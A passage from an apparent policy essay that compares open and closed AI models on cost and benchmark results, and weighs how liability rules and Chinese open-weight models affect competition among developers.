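Amazon (2026) provides a more current comparison. It tested Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026, against Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. The first two rows of the table use unpublished tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. The next three use public benchmarks, and the last gives the average cost per software task.

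| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software tasks, % passed | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's longest tasks, % passed | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE, coding, % passed | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding, % passed | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, professional work, score | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Average cost of one of Amazon's software tasks | $1.41 | $1.58 | About $14 |

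The cost for Opus is inferred from Amazon's statement, quoted by The Rundown AI, that Ergo did the work at a tenth of the price. Amazon ran most of these tests itself, but AutomationBench-AA is an independent leaderboard.

On two of the three public benchmarks, the open models beat Opus. On Amazon's unpublished tasks, Opus led by about 20 points, and by nearly 40 on the longest ones. Nagle and Yue list poor benchmarks as one possible reason customers stay with closed models, and these results support that explanation. If public tests overstate how well open models perform, customers could not have saved some of the $24.8 billion without getting worse work.

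A cheaper model can also cost more overall if engineers have to fix its failures. Ergo fails 34.6% of Amazon's software tasks and Opus fails 14.7%, but Opus costs about $12.70 more per task. Opus is the better buy if each failure costs a company more than about $64 in an engineer's time, and Ergo is the better buy if it costs less. This fits the split in *State of AI* between high-value work and low-cost, high-volume work.

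The price gap also varies with the job. The programmer Adam Bien gave Ergo and Opus the same podcast transcript to summarise, and reports in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* that Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus $1.04. Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo 20. This was a single run, but the seller's figure of "a tenth of the cost" also depends on the tasks the seller chose.

### Where openness leaves the market concentrated

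Atkinson argues that open models leave the existing oligopoly in place. Large companies still have the advantages of scale, brand recognition and an early start, and they release many of the best-known open models. Nagle and Yue's data are consistent with the last point, since every heavily used model in their sample, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university, a non-profit or an individual.

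A company can give away a model because it sells something else that the model needs. Alibaba's Qwen draws customers to Alibaba Cloud, according to Sharma, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it published Kimi K3. Amazon rents out computers that run Ergo and designs chips for them. In these cases, competition between models may increase while customers still depend on a few cloud companies.

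The 16 companies selling DeepSeek-V3 pushed its price down because they were free to compete. A developer can avoid much of that price pressure if its licence lets it refuse the biggest hosts or charge them. Anyone may run, modify and redistribute Ergo, but The Rundown AI reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Amazon before selling access to it. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause for large hosts.

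Hardware limits competition too. Govrin puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At the usual two bytes each, these would fill over five terabytes of specialised memory, far more than a small firm owns. However, Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, and one good graphics card can run many of these. The concentration argument is therefore strongest for the most capable open models and weak for the small ones that make up most downloads.

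Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues that open models discourage investment in frontier models, a view that Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports and disputes. If a rival can match an expensive new model in three months and give the result away, the developer has little time to earn back its cost. On this view, a liability rule that discouraged open release would help competition at the frontier by protecting the profits from frontier models. The evidence from 2025 is against him. Closed models kept 96% of OpenRouter's revenue even as open ones caught up faster, and companies spent an estimated $520 billion on AI infrastructure, though that figure doesn't show how much they would have spent without open rivals.

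### Who bears the cost of each rule

Much of the cost of a lawsuit is the same for large and small defendants. The implant cases cost DuPont about $4 million a year. That amount would be negligible for Meta, but it would be a fifth of revenue for a developer earning $20 million a year. A large company can also spread the risk over many products and bargain with insurers. In the implant market, the six largest device makers lost the least.

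Mid-sized developers are the most likely to stop publishing model weights under a release-responsibility rule, because they have enough money to be worth suing but not enough to survive several lawsuits. Volunteers with no assets have little to fear from a lawsuit. Mid-sized developers may also have the best chance of challenging the largest firms, and if they withdrew, the market would consist mostly of very large firms and hobbyists.

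A current-control rule exposes a small developer to less liability if it releases its model's weights, because someone else then runs the model. But the developer gives up hosting income, and the business of running its model goes to companies that can afford insurance and monitoring staff. The rule could lead to more open models but fewer independent companies earning money from them.

Liability matters to customers as well as developers. Nagle and Yue suggest, without testing it, that some customers pay more for closed models because an established provider offers "legal recourse and accountability". Under a current-control rule, a hospital that ran a downloaded model would pay if the model gave a wrong dose, whereas if it used a hosted model, the host would bear at least part of the cost. A hospital has assets to lose, so it will prefer the host. A start-up with no money has nothing to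 lose to a claim and will take the cheaper download. The rule could therefore encourage developers to release open models but drive responsible customers away, leaving the models to users who cannot compensate anyone they harm.

Companies that host open models could keep customers from leaving by taking on liability for injuries and charging for it. In an MIT Sloan article, Nagle compares these companies to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux system and takes on risks such as downtime and security failures. If insurance added 10 cents per million tokens to the price of every model, the average open model in Nagle and Yue's data would cost 43% more and the average closed model 5% more. Open models would still be far cheaper, so this increase alone would not drive many customers away. But insurers might charge much more for models whose safeguards they consider weak.

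### Replacement by Chinese models

If American and European developers stopped publishing weights, many users could readily switch to Chinese models. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese share of new modified versions rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

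Download counts are a rough measure. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) removed duplicates using Hugging Face's internal records, which are more precise than the public counts. The Chinese lead also appears in actual use. Among the most popular open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

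A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, and its results show closer competition. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own tasks but lost to it on most of the public benchmarks.

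None of this shows that liability caused the change. Chinese developers took the lead by releasing better models more often, at a time when American developers faced little legal risk for publishing. Strong American models still attract users. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of other models of similar size and age, and among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well. This suggests that American developers would lose users if a rule stopped such releases, and many of those users would probably choose a Chinese model. Just Security makes the same prediction about shutting down American open development altogether.

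Replacement by foreign models weakens deterrence too. Suppose a release-responsibility rule persuades an American developer to shelve a model that would have caused 50 units of harm, and 80% of its users move to an equally dangerous Chinese one. The rule prevents 10 units of harm, and victims of the other 40 can no longer sue a developer with assets in the United States. The amount of harm prevented depends heavily on the share of users who switch. That share would be high for a model that resembles Qwen and low for one far ahead of anything available from China, which is also the model whose release would be most dangerous.

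A strict liability rule makes the American developer pay for every injury that victims can trace to its model, even if the criminal would otherwise have used Qwen. Under negligence, a jury can consider whether the release added much danger when comparable models were already available. Negligence is therefore less likely to drive users of ordinary models to foreign developers, and it still discourages the release of a uniquely dangerous model.

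Governments can also act against the companies that host foreign models, since their courts can reach those companies. Sharma reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would be a current-control rule that applied only to foreign weights. Commercial hosts would probably drop the models or raise their prices, but a firm running Qwen privately would be hard to find, and a criminal would be unaffected. Brookings compares bans on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices for buyers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-model company on its trade blacklist over the copying of American models, and was relying on narrower limits such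 as bans on government purchases.

The supply of open models from China may not last either. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits that could cover open weights. According to AsiaOne, the draft controls Beijing published in October would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that it wants open releases to continue. The Atlantic Council reports that Xi Jinping has made open-source AI an explicit part of China's foreign policy, but that Alibaba had been keeping its strongest Qwen models closed. If Chinese developers came to prefer hosting their models for the same commercial reasons as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Western rule had already discouraged open releases, customers would have far fewer alternatives than they have now.
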